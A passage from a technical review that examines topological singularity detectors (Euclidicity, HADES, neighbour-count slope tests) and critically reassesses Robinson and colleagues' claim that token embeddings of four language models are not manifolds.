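| 50 | 0.424 | 0.085 |
| 60 | 0.414 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.055 |

At $n=50$, the score accounts for 18 percent of the variation in the SemEval counts and less than 1 percent in the WordNet counts. The SemEval correlation is 0.424, but the sample has 100 words, so the uncertainty runs from about 0.25 to 0.57. Word frequency is unlikely to explain this correlation, even though common words have more meanings, because its own correlation with the score is −0.006.

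Jakubowski and colleagues attribute the weak WordNet result to a training text that gives poor vectors for other words and to WordNet's very fine distinctions between senses. Both could plausibly lower the correlation, but neither explains why it is highest at $n=10$, a size they consider too small to capture several meanings.

In a second experiment, Jakubowski and colleagues looked for the pieces directly by clustering each word's neighbours and assigning each use of the word to the cluster that shared the most words with the surrounding paragraph. This method ranked second among those they compared, by the product of two standard scores. But it worked best with 5,000 neighbours, or 4 percent of the vocabulary, which is too many to count as a local neighbourhood. They suggest that a second meaning disturbs the nearest 50 words even when none of them is related to that meaning. If so, the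 score responds to something other than the separate pieces expected from the gluing argument.

The method has no null hypothesis and no threshold above which a point counts as singular. The reported p-values are for the correlations, so the experiments support a link between senses and the geometry of word vectors but don't establish a singularity at any particular word. The experiments used a type of word vector that predates large language models. Jakubowski and colleagues expected the effect to be weaker in models that give a word different vectors in different contexts, but a model's token embeddings still assign one vector to each token. Robinson and colleagues test for changes in the slope of neighbour counts, and they regard their rejections of the null hypothesis as consistent with the polysemy explanation.

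### Comparing a ring of neighbours with a flat ring

In *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales*, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck (2022) score a data point $x$ by comparing the data around it with random points from a flat space. They first estimate the local dimension $n$. They then take the data points whose distance from $x$ lies between $r$ and $s$, and draw the same number of random points from a flat $n$-dimensional ring with the same radii. For both sets of points, they compute the persistent homology in degree $n-1$, which detects loops when $n=2$ and hollows when $n=3$.

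The bottleneck distance measures how much the two results differ. It pairs the features of one ring with those of the other so that the largest mismatch in a birth or death is as small as possible (a feature without a partner pairs with one of zero lifetime), and returns that mismatch. The score, called Euclidicity, is the average over a grid of $C$ pairs of radii:

$$\mathfrak{E}(x) \approx \frac{1}{C}\sum_{(r,s)} d_B^{\,r,s}(\text{data ring},\ \text{flat ring}).$$

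Low values mean that the neighbourhood resembles flat space. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck prove that on a smooth manifold the score falls below any chosen value if the sample is large enough and the rings are small enough. In theory this limits false alarms, but the required sample size is not known in advance. They give no p-value or cut-off, and argue that the degree of departure from flatness is more useful than a yes-or-no decision.

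The score could miss some singularities, such as the point where a needle pierces a sheet. The neighbours of that point form one ring on the sheet and two short segments on the needle. With $n=2$ the method compares only loops, and both the data and the flat reference have one loop.

The results are good on shapes with known singularities. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck glued two spheres together at one point, in dimensions 2, 3 and 4, and compared that point's score with the scores of 50 random points. The gluing point was a clear outlier each time. But scores also varied a lot among ordinary points, which would make it hard to choose a cut-off for data whose singularities are unknown.

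They also scored raw pixel data from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images. MNIST scores ranged from 1.1 to 5.3 and were lowest for simple images such as the digit 1. A small network misclassified high-scoring images more often. After rescaling, the average score was 0.39 for misclassified digits and 0.33 for correctly classified ones ($p=2.8\times10^{-5}$). This could be because difficult images lie near singularities, but unusual images in sparsely sampled regions would produce the same difference. Another data set contains 33 measurements for each of about 220,000 cells as they developed into two lineages, so it should contain a branch. The 1,000 highest-scoring cells mostly had estimated dimensions of 12 to 14, compared with 13 to 16 for the lowest-scoring. One would expect lower estimates near lower-dimensional pieces, but the two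 ranges overlap.

### Comparing the neighbours with a uniform disc

*HADES* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023) uses the whole neighbourhood instead of the ring and applies a significance test. The null hypothesis is that a point's neighbours are spread evenly over a flat disc, or a ball if the dimension is above 2.

Their algorithm, HADES, collects all data points within distance $r$ of the chosen point and applies principal component analysis. It keeps as many directions as it needs to account for a set share of the variance, typically 70 to 95 percent, and this number is the estimated dimension. It then measures how far the flattened neighbours are from a uniform distribution on the disc of that dimension, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

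$$\Delta^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(U,U') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,U).$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random neighbours, $U$ and $U'$ are random points in the disc, and the kernel $\kappa$ measures how similar two points are. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and $\Delta^2$ is zero.

At a right-angled crossing of two lines, both directions have the same variance, so the algorithm keeps both and compares the neighbours with a two-dimensional disc. The discrepancy is large because half of the neighbours lie within half the radius, compared with a quarter of the points in a uniform disc, and the wedges between the lines are empty. Simulated samples from a uniform disc show how often chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least as large, which gives a p-value for each data point.

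Lim and colleagues' algorithm looks for a bend in the distribution of p-values, rather than using a fixed significance level, and labels every point beyond the bend singular. It also tries many combinations of radius, variance threshold and kernel, and selects the one whose singular points form the cleanest groups. Since the data determine both the cut-off and the settings, the p-values no longer control the rate of false rejections. One could fix the settings and apply a Bonferroni correction, but this would rely on p-values near one in a million, which the algorithm has to extrapolate beyond its simulations.

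A separate score tests the manifold hypothesis for the whole data set. On a manifold, the p-values $p_1,\dots,p_n$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 80 out of 8,000 should be below 0.01. If 400 are, the ratio is 5. The score is the largest such ratio over several levels $q$:

$$\max_q \frac{\#\{i : p_i \le q\}}{nq}.$$

Lim and colleagues computed this score for 160 artificial manifolds and 120 artificial shapes with singularities. With 8,000 points per shape, every singular shape scored higher than every manifold. But they did not derive a cut-off with a known error rate. The p-values of overlapping neighbourhoods are not independent, because the neighbourhoods share data points, and the argument that this matters little is heuristic.

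They also prove a guarantee for single points when two smooth manifolds of equal dimension cross at an angle bounded away from zero and are sampled uniformly. With enough data and suitable settings, points close to the crossing score above some threshold, and points far from it score below half that threshold. Points at intermediate distances may score high or low. The theorem doesn't cover cusps, noise or a line attached to a surface, though in experiments the algorithm did find singularities where a line meets a surface.

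The best evidence on real data comes from 6,040 configurations of the ring-shaped molecule cyclo-octane, each represented as a point in 24 dimensions. Earlier work had found that these points form a sphere and a Klein bottle (a closed surface with no inside) that meet along two circles. HADES recovered both circles in about five seconds, whereas an earlier method based on persistent homology had taken hours. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose true shapes are unknown, HADES gave the highest scores to odd-looking images. Lim and colleagues attribute this to a lack of similar images nearby, which makes the local distribution uneven. Such unevenness is a reason to reject uniformity without being evidence of a singularity.

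### Scale, uneven sampling and noise

Like neighbour counts, the detectors depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck average over many radii, the largest being the distance to the 50th neighbour, which adapts to the local density. In their comparison, a method with one fixed scale gave high scores to many ordinary points. Averaging does not remove the dependence on scale. When they increased the largest radius on a doughnut shape pinched at one point, their method still found the pinch, but high scores spread to more of the surface. Huntsman (2026), in *Peel neighborhoods*, avoids a preset radius by growing a ball around each point until that point is no longer among the ball's outermost points. The resulting detector flags abrupt changes in local dimension, and Huntsman reports that it is faster than the best existing methods and at least competitive with them in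 accuracy.

Uneven sampling causes false rejections, and more data can make them more likely. Suppose points lie on a straight line, but 60 percent of the neighbours of $x$ are on its right. With 20 neighbours, a split of 12 to 8 is consistent with uniform sampling. With 200, a split of 120 to 80 has a p-value of about 0.006, so a test for uniformity would reject the line at the 0.01 level. Shrinking the radius helps because the density varies less within each neighbourhood, but it leaves fewer neighbours. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck found similar score distributions on the pinched doughnut with 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 points. This tests the effect of overall density, but not of density that changes within a neighbourhood, because the doughnut and their reference ring are both sampled uniformly.

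Noise can hide real singularities. It thickens two crossing lines into two crossing tubes, and a ball smaller than the tubes' radius is full of points in every direction, even at the crossing, so HADES would find nothing unusual there. The radius has to be larger than the noise but small compared with the bends in the data. Lim and colleagues estimate the radius beyond which the local dimension stops changing, then try radii from 1.5 to 5 times as large. With this procedure they found the singularities in several noisy two- and three-dimensional shapes.

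### Loss of power in high dimensions

The computation required for persistent homology grows rapidly with dimension. Lim and colleagues put the worst case for $k$ neighbours in $d$ dimensions on the order of $k^{3d+3}$ operations, which is about $10^{56}$ for 50 neighbours in 10 dimensions. The number of operations in their own test grows as $k^2D$, where $D$ is the ambient dimension, and is about $10^7$ for 50 neighbours and activations with 4,096 coordinates. They also found that the lifetime of the feature that identifies a sphere shrinks as the dimension rises, until the feature resembles sampling noise. Jakubowski and colleagues avoid both problems by using only degree 0, but this ignores loops and hollows.

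The sample also has to grow with the dimension. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck used 20,000 points for the glued spheres in dimension 2 and multiplied that number by 10 for each further dimension. At that rate, dimension 10 would require $2\times10^{12}$ points. For MNIST they assumed a dimension of 10 and used 50 neighbours. Those neighbours have to reveal a nine-dimensional shell, which takes at least 20 points even in a perfectly symmetrical arrangement. They acknowledge that high-dimensional data may need more neighbours, and that the score is reliable only if the assumed dimension is right. Yet the MNIST scores hardly changed when they assumed 5, 10 or 15 dimensions. They interpret this as stability, but at most one of these dimensions can be correct, so the score may equally have been insensitive to the structure it was meant to detect.

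Lim and colleagues tested HADES on artificial balls, spheres and discs with between 1 and 10 dimensions. Their measure of accuracy, the probability that a randomly chosen singular point scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, was at least 0.89 in every case. But they had to enlarge the neighbourhoods in higher dimensions to keep enough neighbours. For a solid ball of radius 1, the neighbourhood radius grew from 0.02 in dimension 1 to 0.46 in dimension 5. They label every point within half a neighbourhood radius of the ball's edge as singular. In dimension 5, they therefore label 73 percent of the ball as singular, although a solid ball is a manifold with boundary.

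The difficulty may be even greater for language models. Robinson and colleagues measured a slope of 53 near the token "#" in GPT-2, but principal component analysis of 50 neighbours there would return a dimension of at most 49, because 50 points span at most 49 dimensions around their mean.

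## The test on token embeddings of four language models

For each token, Robinson and colleagues count the tokens within each distance of it and test whether the slope of the resulting curve changes in a way that would not occur in a smooth space. This avoids having to reconstruct the shape of a high-dimensional neighbourhood from a few dozen points. The test gives a p-value for every token in a model's vocabulary and needs only the distances between tokens. It took about 12 hours per model on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, and computing the distances took nearly all of that time.

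The test grew out of an earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), which estimated the dimension and scalar curvature around tokens in GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Scalar curvature compares the volume of a small ball with that of a flat ball of the same radius, and it is negative where volume grows faster than in flat space. The paper concluded that the token embeddings form a stratified manifold whose pieces have significantly negative curvature, and that dimension and curvature correlate with how fluently the models generate text. In most of the models, some tokens had an estimated dimension of zero. But the conclusion relied on estimates that differed from token to token, and the paper had no rigorous test of how large a difference chance could produce. Robinson, Dey and Chiang introduced such a test in 2025 and added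 a fourth model, Pythia-6.9B.

### Slopes below an assumed reach

For each token, the procedure counts the other tokens within each distance up to an assumed reach. It then estimates the slope of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance, and looks for distances at which the slope changes. It considers only distances below the assumed reach because a change of slope at larger distances is not evidence against a manifold.

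On a manifold, the curve should be a straight line because the dimension is the same everywhere. Robinson and colleagues therefore reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly in either direction. A fibre bundle allows the slope to fall as the distance grows, so they reject the fibre bundle hypothesis only if the slope rises significantly. They run the fibre bundle test separately for smaller and larger distances, which makes three tests per token, each at a significance level of 0.001.

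Three tokens from GPT-2 illustrate the method. The curve for "#" has a constant slope of about 53, which gives no evidence against a manifold or a fibre bundle. The slope for "¢" changes at a distance of about 3.9, which is evidence against a manifold but not against a fibre bundle. The slope for "$" changes at 3.8 and again at 4.0, and the second change is evidence against a fibre bundle as well. None of the three tokens reaches the 0.001 significance level or is among the reported rejections.

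The plot of these curves that Robinson and colleagues show covers distances from 3.6 to 4.0 and counts from 10 to 1,000. The range is narrow because, at a slope of 53, a small increase in distance multiplies the count enormously:

$$\left(\frac{4.0}{3.6}\right)^{53} \approx 270.$$

If ten tokens lay within 3.6 of "#", about 2,700 would lie within 4.0. Extending the line to smaller distances puts the nearest token at about 3.45. The test therefore has to detect a change of slope within a thin shell, with no data any closer to the token.

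### Why the slope of a fibre bundle should not rise

The test rests on a theorem about volumes. Let $T$ be the space from which the tokens come and $S$ the base of the fibre bundle. Let $V(r)$ be the share of the distribution within distance $r$ of a given token. Robinson and colleagues prove that each token has a radius $\rho$ at which the growth changes:

$$V(r) = \begin{cases} O(r^{\dim T}) & \text{if } r \le \rho,\\ V(\rho) + O\big((r-\rho)^{\dim S}\big) & \text{if } r \ge \rho,\end{cases}$$

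where $O(r^k)$ means at most a constant times $r^k$, for small $r$.

As with the strip, a ball grows in all of the space's dimensions up to the radius $\rho$ and only along the base beyond it. The base never has more dimensions than the whole space, so the slope falls or stays the same. It could rise only if the larger ball reached directions that do not exist near the token. An ordinary manifold is a bundle whose fibres are single points, so its base has the same dimension as the whole space and the slope stays constant.

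Robinson and colleagues checked the method on random points from such a strip, and the measured counts followed the theoretical curve. They also describe a space that is a strip in one part and a bare line in another, so its fibre changes dimension. The slope rises with distance around only one of the two points they chose in this space, which is one reason they call a failure to reject uninformative. Both examples have slopes of 1 and 2, which are far easier to measure than a slope of 53.

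The rule about falling slopes is only approximate, because the proof requires distances much smaller than the reach. On a circle of radius 1, curvature raises the slope from 1.00 at distance 0.1 to 1.02 at 0.5 and 1.10 at 1. With enough points, the test would reject the fibre bundle hypothesis for this circle if the assumed reach were 1. On high-dimensional spheres, the slope can fall as distance increases. On a 53-dimensional sphere of radius 4, it is about 41 at distance 3.6 and about 37 at distance 4.0, so a powerful enough test would reject the manifold hypothesis even though the sphere is a smooth manifold of reach 4.

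Negative curvature, like the circle's bend, makes the slope rise slightly with distance even where the space is smooth, because volume grows faster in negatively curved space than in flat space. If the 2024 estimates of curvature are right, negative curvature rather than a singularity may explain some rising slopes in GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral.

### Rejections and dimensions in the four models

Apart from GPT-2, the models all date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters. Llemma, a model for mathematics, has the same vocabulary of 32,016 tokens as Mistral, so the two can be compared directly. The figures below come from the preprint; the final version of October 2025 has different tables.

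| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Smallest p-value | Fibre bundle rejections, smaller radii | Fibre bundle rejections, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | $2.8\times10^{-8}$ | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | $4.3\times10^{-9}$ | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | $1.6\times10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0 |

The irregular tokens are varied. GPT-2's include "Xan", "chemist", "laughable", "Disney" and "Malaysian"; Llemma's include "clojure" (a programming language) and "Leopold"; Mistral's include "ember", "monitor" and the asterisk; and Pythia's include "psychotic", "1990" and "Austria".

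Robinson and colleagues also have a second argument, which does not use the p-values. A manifold has a single dimension, but the estimated dimension varies widely between tokens:

| Model | Smaller radii: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Larger radii: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
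| Mistral-7B | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

In GPT-2 the estimates form at least three peaks. On their poster, Robinson and colleagues associate one peak with numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions, another with single English words, and a third mostly with word fragments. If the variation were pure noise, the peaks probably wouldn't match kinds of tokens.

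*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses a measure of intrinsic dimension to argue that token embeddings do lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. The measure assigns a dimension to each token separately. Tokens with a low dimension often belong to clusters with a coherent meaning, while those with a high dimension do not. Both groups of researchers thus find that dimension varies with the kind of token, so they disagree less than it seems. This variation fits the idea that the embeddings occupy a small part of the available space, but it is hard to reconcile with a single manifold of fixed dimension.

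Some of the estimates in the table cannot be taken literally. For at least half of Llemma's tokens, the estimated dimension at smaller radii is exactly 4,096, the number of coordinates in an embedding. With that dimension, a token's thousandth-nearest neighbour would be only 0.11 percent further away than its tenth. The figure is more likely to be an upper limit set by the method than a measurement.

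The quartiles also give reason to doubt the test's power. In GPT-2 the median estimated dimension is 389 at smaller radii and 14 at larger ones, whereas a manifold would have the same dimension at both. Yet the test finds a significant change of slope at only 68 of 50,257 tokens. If the drop from 389 to 14 is typical of individual tokens, the test misses it at almost every token. If the drop mostly reflects noise in the slopes, these estimates are weak evidence that the true dimension varies.

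### Correcting for tens of thousands of tests

Robinson and colleagues state in the published paper's abstract that the tests frequently reject the null hypothesis. In the preprint's tables, the manifold test rejects it at 0.10 to 0.14 percent of tokens, which amounts to 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma, 40 in Mistral and 54 in Pythia. At a significance level of 0.001, chance alone would give 0.1 percent, or about 50, 32, 32 and 50 rejections respectively. Only GPT-2's total stands out. If the tests were independent, a count of 68 or more would occur by chance about one time in a hundred, but they are not independent because nearby tokens share neighbours.

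In the caption to the preprint's results table, Robinson and colleagues describe the smallest p-values as "accounting for multiple testing", but they do not name a correction there. The values in the table agree with the smallest ones in their lists of tokens. These lists give the p-value of every irregular token, which makes it possible to check how the 195 rejections are distributed:

| P-value | Expected by chance, all four models | Listed |
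|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 148 | 147 |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 15 | 30 |
| Below 0.00001 | 1.6 | 18 |

Three quarters of the rejections have p-values above 0.0001, almost exactly as many as chance would produce. If the listed values had already been corrected for the size of the vocabulary, this agreement would be a coincidence. The close match is also partly luck, since GPT-2 has 57 of these rejections where chance predicts 45, and Llemma has 18 where chance predicts 29. The real evidence is in the last row, which has 18 tokens where chance would produce one or two.

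A Bonferroni correction for the whole vocabulary lowers the significance level from 0.05 to about $1.0\times10^{-6}$ for GPT-2 and Pythia and $1.6\times10^{-6}$ for Llemma and Mistral. Seven tokens remain significant: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia. Since the method can examine two changes of slope per token, one could argue for halving the level. This removes "agu" and the Cyrillic token, leaving five tokens, with at least one in each model. One significant token is enough to reject the hypothesis that all of a model's token embeddings lie on one manifold with the assumed reach, so the hypothesis is still rejected for all four models after the correction.

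The rejection of the fibre bundle hypothesis is much less secure, because only one token in one model provides significant evidence for it after correction for multiple tests. Robinson and colleagues report the rejection for GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral. But the smallest p-value is about 0.0003 in Llemma and 0.00008 in Mistral, and neither is significant after correcting for 32,016 tokens. The exception is the token "Xan" in GPT-2, with a p-value of $3\times10^{-8}$.

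A list of irregular tokens needs a different standard, because readers want to know how many entries are false. A common choice is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the $k$-th smallest of $n$ p-values with $0.05k/n$ and keeps every token up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. If the dependence between the tests meets certain conditions, the expected share of false entries is at most 5 percent. The procedure keeps 15 of the 195 tokens in the preprint's lists (2 in GPT-2, 6 in Llemma, 3 in Mistral and 4 in Pythia). Most of the other 180 are probably false alarms, but the test can't identify which ones.

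These results depend on the p-values being accurate down to about one in ten million, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Every token within distance 3.7 is also within 3.8, so the errors in the counts at neighbouring distances are strongly correlated. A slope test that treated these errors as independent would underestimate the noise. If the test statistic is normally distributed and its true spread is 25 percent larger than assumed, a p-value of $10^{-7}$ should be about $2\times10^{-5}$, which would not be significant after the correction.

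The first row of the table is some evidence against an error that is the same at every token. Such an error would have multiplied the rejections near the 0.001 level several times over, and there is no such excess. There could still be an error at a few tokens with unusual curves, and those could be the ones with the smallest p-values. To help settle this, one could simulate 50,257 points from a smooth manifold of about 50 dimensions, run the whole procedure, and count the p-values below one in a million.

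### The choice of reach, and uneven density

Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting plots of count against distance for a random sample of tokens. They list this as a limitation of the test because the reach is difficult to estimate from a sample. If the true reach is smaller than they assumed, a change of slope may occur at a distance where a manifold can have one. They argue that any manifold that fits the data well would then have to be highly curved, so they conclude that the embeddings cannot lie on a manifold with a *large* reach.

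For GPT-2, a large reach means one greater than 4. The test counts the change of slope at distance 4.0 from "$" against the fibre bundle hypothesis, so the assumed reach must be greater than that, and the theorem needs it to be much greater. A manifold of reach 4 bends no more sharply than a circle of radius 4. The nearest neighbours of "#" are about 3.5 away, so the test rejects only manifolds that stay nearly flat across the gap between one token and the next. It does not exclude a manifold of reach 2, which is highly curved by this standard. Such a manifold may not be useful, though, because with so few tokens per bend it could pass through almost any arrangement of them.

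Choosing the cut-off by eye is also risky because the researchers look at the same kind of curve they then test, and a conspicuous corner in a plot might influence where they place the cut-off. They could avoid this by setting the reach on one group of tokens and testing another, or by reporting the rejections for several values of the reach.

Uneven density is a problem even if the reach is right. Suppose we draw 50,257 points from a normal distribution in 768 dimensions. The space is flat, with no singularities, and its dimension is 768 everywhere. But around a typical point, the slope is about 160 at the distance of the tenth neighbour and about 105 at the distance of the thousandth. This is because the density decreases away from the centre, and even a ball holding only ten points is wide enough for the change in density to affect the slope. The theorem holds for any smooth density, but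 only at distances so small that the density hardly changes, and points drawn this way have no neighbours that close.

A test with enough power would therefore reject the manifold hypothesis for this cloud. It would not reject the fibre bundle hypothesis, because the slope falls. The slope can rise only if the density increases away from the token. For example, if a flat plane has one point per unit of area within distance 10 of a token and four per unit of area beyond, the slope is 2 up to distance 10. Between 10 and 20, the count rises from 314 to 4,084, which gives a slope of 3.7. A token just outside a dense cluster could produce a similar curve on a flat surface. "Xan" may be such a token, or it may be a singularity, and its p-value does not show which.

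The slope varies somewhat even in the round cloud, where the space is flat and its dimension is constant. At the tenth neighbour, the slope is about 235 for a point twice as far from the centre as a typical one, compared with 160 for the typical point. GPT-2's quartiles of 20 and 531 are much further apart. This wider spread and the match between the peaks and kinds of tokens make it likely that part of the variation in GPT-2's slopes reflects real differences in dimension.

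### What the irregular tokens have in common

Robinson and colleagues look for patterns in the lists of irregular tokens. They describe GPT-2's as tokens that can only begin a word, but this is true of 45 of the 68 in their tables. That share is hard to interpret without knowing the share of such tokens in the whole vocabulary. They describe Pythia's irregular tokens as nearly all word fragments or meaningless short strings, although the list also contains "Hebrew", "chairman" and "Austria".

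The comparison between Llemma and Mistral is more informative, because a token can appear in both lists. No token that can be matched appears in both, though some Cyrillic tokens can't be checked because the tables show only a placeholder for them. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that training affects each model's embeddings in a distinctive way. But two lists of 33 and 40 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,016 would share 0.04 tokens on average, so lists made up mostly of false alarms would probably share none either. Training one model twice from different random starting points and comparing the two lists would show whether any irregular tokens recur.

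The lack of overlap also casts doubt on the idea that irregularity comes from words with several meanings. Robinson and colleagues point to "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb, and to "aunder", which becomes "launder" when an "l" is added. "Monitor" has the same meanings in Llemma's vocabulary as in Mistral's, yet only Mistral's list includes it. None of the three p-values remains significant after correction for multiple testing. Robinson and colleagues also state that fibre bundle rejections are more frequent at larger radii, which they consider consistent with this explanation, but their table lists 13 at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

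The test also cannot identify the kind of irregularity, as they acknowledge. They suggest some candidates from a picture of the neighbourhood of "ember" in Mistral, reduced from 4,096 dimensions to three by principal component analysis. There, "ember" and "P" look like cusps, while ":" and "ly" look like pinch points, where a shape narrows to a single point and widens again. But the reduction itself can create such features. For example, the curve $(t, t^2, t^3)$ is smooth everywhere, but projecting it along the first axis gives the curve $y^2=x^3$, which has a cusp. Establishing that "ember" sits at a cusp would require finding the sharp point in the original 4,096 dimensions, where the nearest tokens may be too far away to reveal it.

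## Whether irregular tokens affect hidden layers and outputs

Token embeddings are a model's input, but most interpretability research is about the activations computed from them. The model's layers could smooth out an irregularity in the embeddings or create one where there was none. Robinson and colleagues argue mathematically that longer context does not permanently remove irregularities and that, under a condition on dimension, most transformers carry them into the output.

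### Longer contexts

$T$ again stands for the hypothetical continuous space that the finitely many known token embeddings come from. A text of $w$ tokens is a point in $T^w$, the space of all lists of $w$ points from $T$. The question is whether $T^w$ can be a manifold when $T$ is not.

Robinson and colleagues rely on the lemma that if $X$ and $X\times Y$ are both manifolds, then so is $Y$. Since $T^w$ is the product of $T^{w-1}$ and $T$, the lemma implies that if $T$ is not a manifold, $T^{w-1}$ and $T^w$ cannot both be manifolds. So if a context length of $w$ removes the singularities, a length of $w+1$ brings them back.

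The lemma is false for topological manifolds. In 1957 R. H. Bing constructed the dogbone space by taking a family of arcs in ordinary three-dimensional space and shrinking each arc to a point. The result is not a manifold, but in 1959 Bing proved that its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. If $X$ is the line and $Y$ is the dogbone space, both of the lemma's conditions hold but its conclusion fails. The proof wrongly treats the projection from $X\times Y$ to $Y$ as a submersion. A submersion is a kind of smooth map between manifolds, so the proof already assumes its conclusion, that $Y$ is a manifold.

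Even a perfect version of the detectors based on persistent homology would miss the singularities of the dogbone space, an exotic space whose homology (pieces, loops and hollows) around each point is the same as in flat space. There is no particular reason to expect token embeddings to resemble this space.

If the dimension changes at a singularity, the conclusion holds without the lemma. Suppose one token sits at the joint of the lollipop, where a piece of dimension 1 meets a piece of dimension 2, and a second token sits at an ordinary point of dimension 2. Near this pair, the space of pairs has a piece of dimension 3 that meets a piece of dimension 4, so the pair is also a singularity. Each further token adds the same number to both dimensions, so they still differ. Any text that contains the first token is therefore singular, whatever its length, which is more than Robinson and colleagues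 claim. Crossings also remain singular. Four half-lines meet where two lines cross, so 16 quarter-planes meet at a pair of tokens that both sit at crossings, whereas only four meet at a point in a flat plane.

A rejection at a token might also come from a sharp bend. In that case $T$ is a smooth manifold with a small reach, and so is $T^w$, because the reach of a product is the smallest reach among its factors. Longer context therefore does not remove the bend either.

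All of this concerns lists of token embeddings before any layer has acted on them. Robinson and colleagues note in a footnote that $T^w$ differs from the model's representation of the whole sequence. They need the second argument to draw any conclusions about what the model computes.

### The condition for reaching the output

A smooth map from a circle into three-dimensional space almost never makes the circle cross itself, but a map into a plane often does. More generally, by Whitney's embedding theorem, almost every smooth map from a compact manifold of dimension $D$ into a space of more than $2D$ dimensions is an embedding. An embedding keeps distinct points distinct and preserves the shape up to continuous stretching and bending, so if the manifold contains a figure-eight, its image does too.

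The theorem of Robinson and colleagues involves the same count of dimensions. Let $Z$ be a manifold of dimension $d$ that contains $T$. Texts of $w$ tokens then lie in a manifold of dimension $wd$. If each output token corresponds to a vector of $\ell$ numbers, $m$ output tokens give $m\ell$ numbers. An embedding should be possible if $m\ell > 2wd$, or

$$m > \frac{2wd}{\ell}.$$

The theorem also requires $m \le w$, so the response can't be longer than the context window. Under these two conditions, a generic set of transformers embeds $T^w$, including its singularities, in the output.

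For Mistral-7B, $w$ and $\ell$ are both 4,096, and the median estimated dimension at smaller radii is 48. The right-hand side is $2\times48=96$, so 97 output tokens are enough. For GPT-2, it is $2\times1{,}024\times389/768\approx1{,}037.3$. This requires 1,038 output tokens, but the window has only 1,024, so the condition fails. The preprint gives these results for all four models, and the last column repeats the calculation with the upper quartile of the estimated dimensions instead of the median:

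| Model | $\ell$ | $w$ | Median $d$ | Output tokens needed | Condition holds | With upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 389 | 1,038 | No | 1,417, no |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 | No | 8,193, no |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | Yes | 441, yes |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | Yes | 471, yes |

Some window length $m$ satisfies both conditions exactly when $2d<\ell$. For GPT-2, $2d$ is 778 and $\ell$ is 768, so the condition fails, but it would hold if the median estimate of $d$ were 383 instead of 389. GPT-2's estimates vary so widely between tokens that no conclusion should depend on a difference of six.

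The condition should also be checked using the largest local dimension in $T$, rather than the median. $Z$ has to contain all of $T$, so its dimension must be at least that large, and up to half of the tokens have a local dimension above the median. A single token with a true local dimension of 2,048 would break the condition for Mistral or Pythia. Robinson and colleagues note that all four models satisfy the condition if one uses the much lower estimates at larger radii. But under their fibre bundle model, those estimates measure only the base, and $Z$ has to contain the fibres too.

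### What "generic" covers

In topology, a property is generic if it holds for almost all maps, meaning that an arbitrarily small change can give it to any map that lacks it. Suppose a model computes exactly the same output for "color" and "colour" in every context. It does not embed $T^w$, because it merges distinct points. Changing its weights by a billionth might separate the two outputs by a similarly tiny amount, and the altered model could then satisfy the theorem, even though no user could tell it from the original.

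The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a particular trained model, and a generic set can occupy a very small share of the space of all models. Trained models also aren't a random sample of that space, since training often rewards treating different inputs alike, while an embedding must keep them distinct.

The "output" in the theorem must mean vectors or probabilities rather than words, because words come from a finite vocabulary and a continuous space cannot be embedded in a finite set.

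Even if the theorem applied to Mistral, it would not settle whether the activations of a middle layer lie on a manifold. Everything that reaches the output passes through every layer, so if the output preserves the shape of $T^w$, the activations of each layer must do so too. But this applies to the activations at all positions taken together, over all $m$ steps of generating the response, whereas the single-manifold claim concerns the cloud of individual activations, each from one position. If $T$ had dimension 48 in Mistral, $T^{4096}$ would have dimension 196,608, too large to embed in the 4,096 coordinates of one activation. Compressing it to fit might remove singularities or create new ones.

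### Whether responses become less stable

In the abstract of the published paper, Robinson and colleagues predict that a prompt containing an irregular token will probably produce a less stable response than a prompt with the same meaning but no irregular token. In the preprint, they also expect outputs to vary widely when someone repeats a prompt containing an irregular token. They report no measurements of either effect in the preprint and leave the question to future experiments.

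Neither prediction follows from the theorem. An embedding preserves a singularity but doesn't limit how fast or slowly the output changes near it. For example, the identity map on a figure-eight preserves the crossing without any instability. The argument is even weaker for repeated prompts, because the model receives the same vectors each time and, apart from rounding, computes the same probabilities. The responses vary because the model draws words at random from those probabilities. A singularity could make them vary more only by spreading the probabilities out, and the theorem doesn't show that it would.

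Robinson and colleagues also point out that interpolation becomes unreliable where a surface is highly curved. This matters when a researcher moves a vector from one token towards another, but in ordinary use a language model looks up the exact vector for each token without interpolating.

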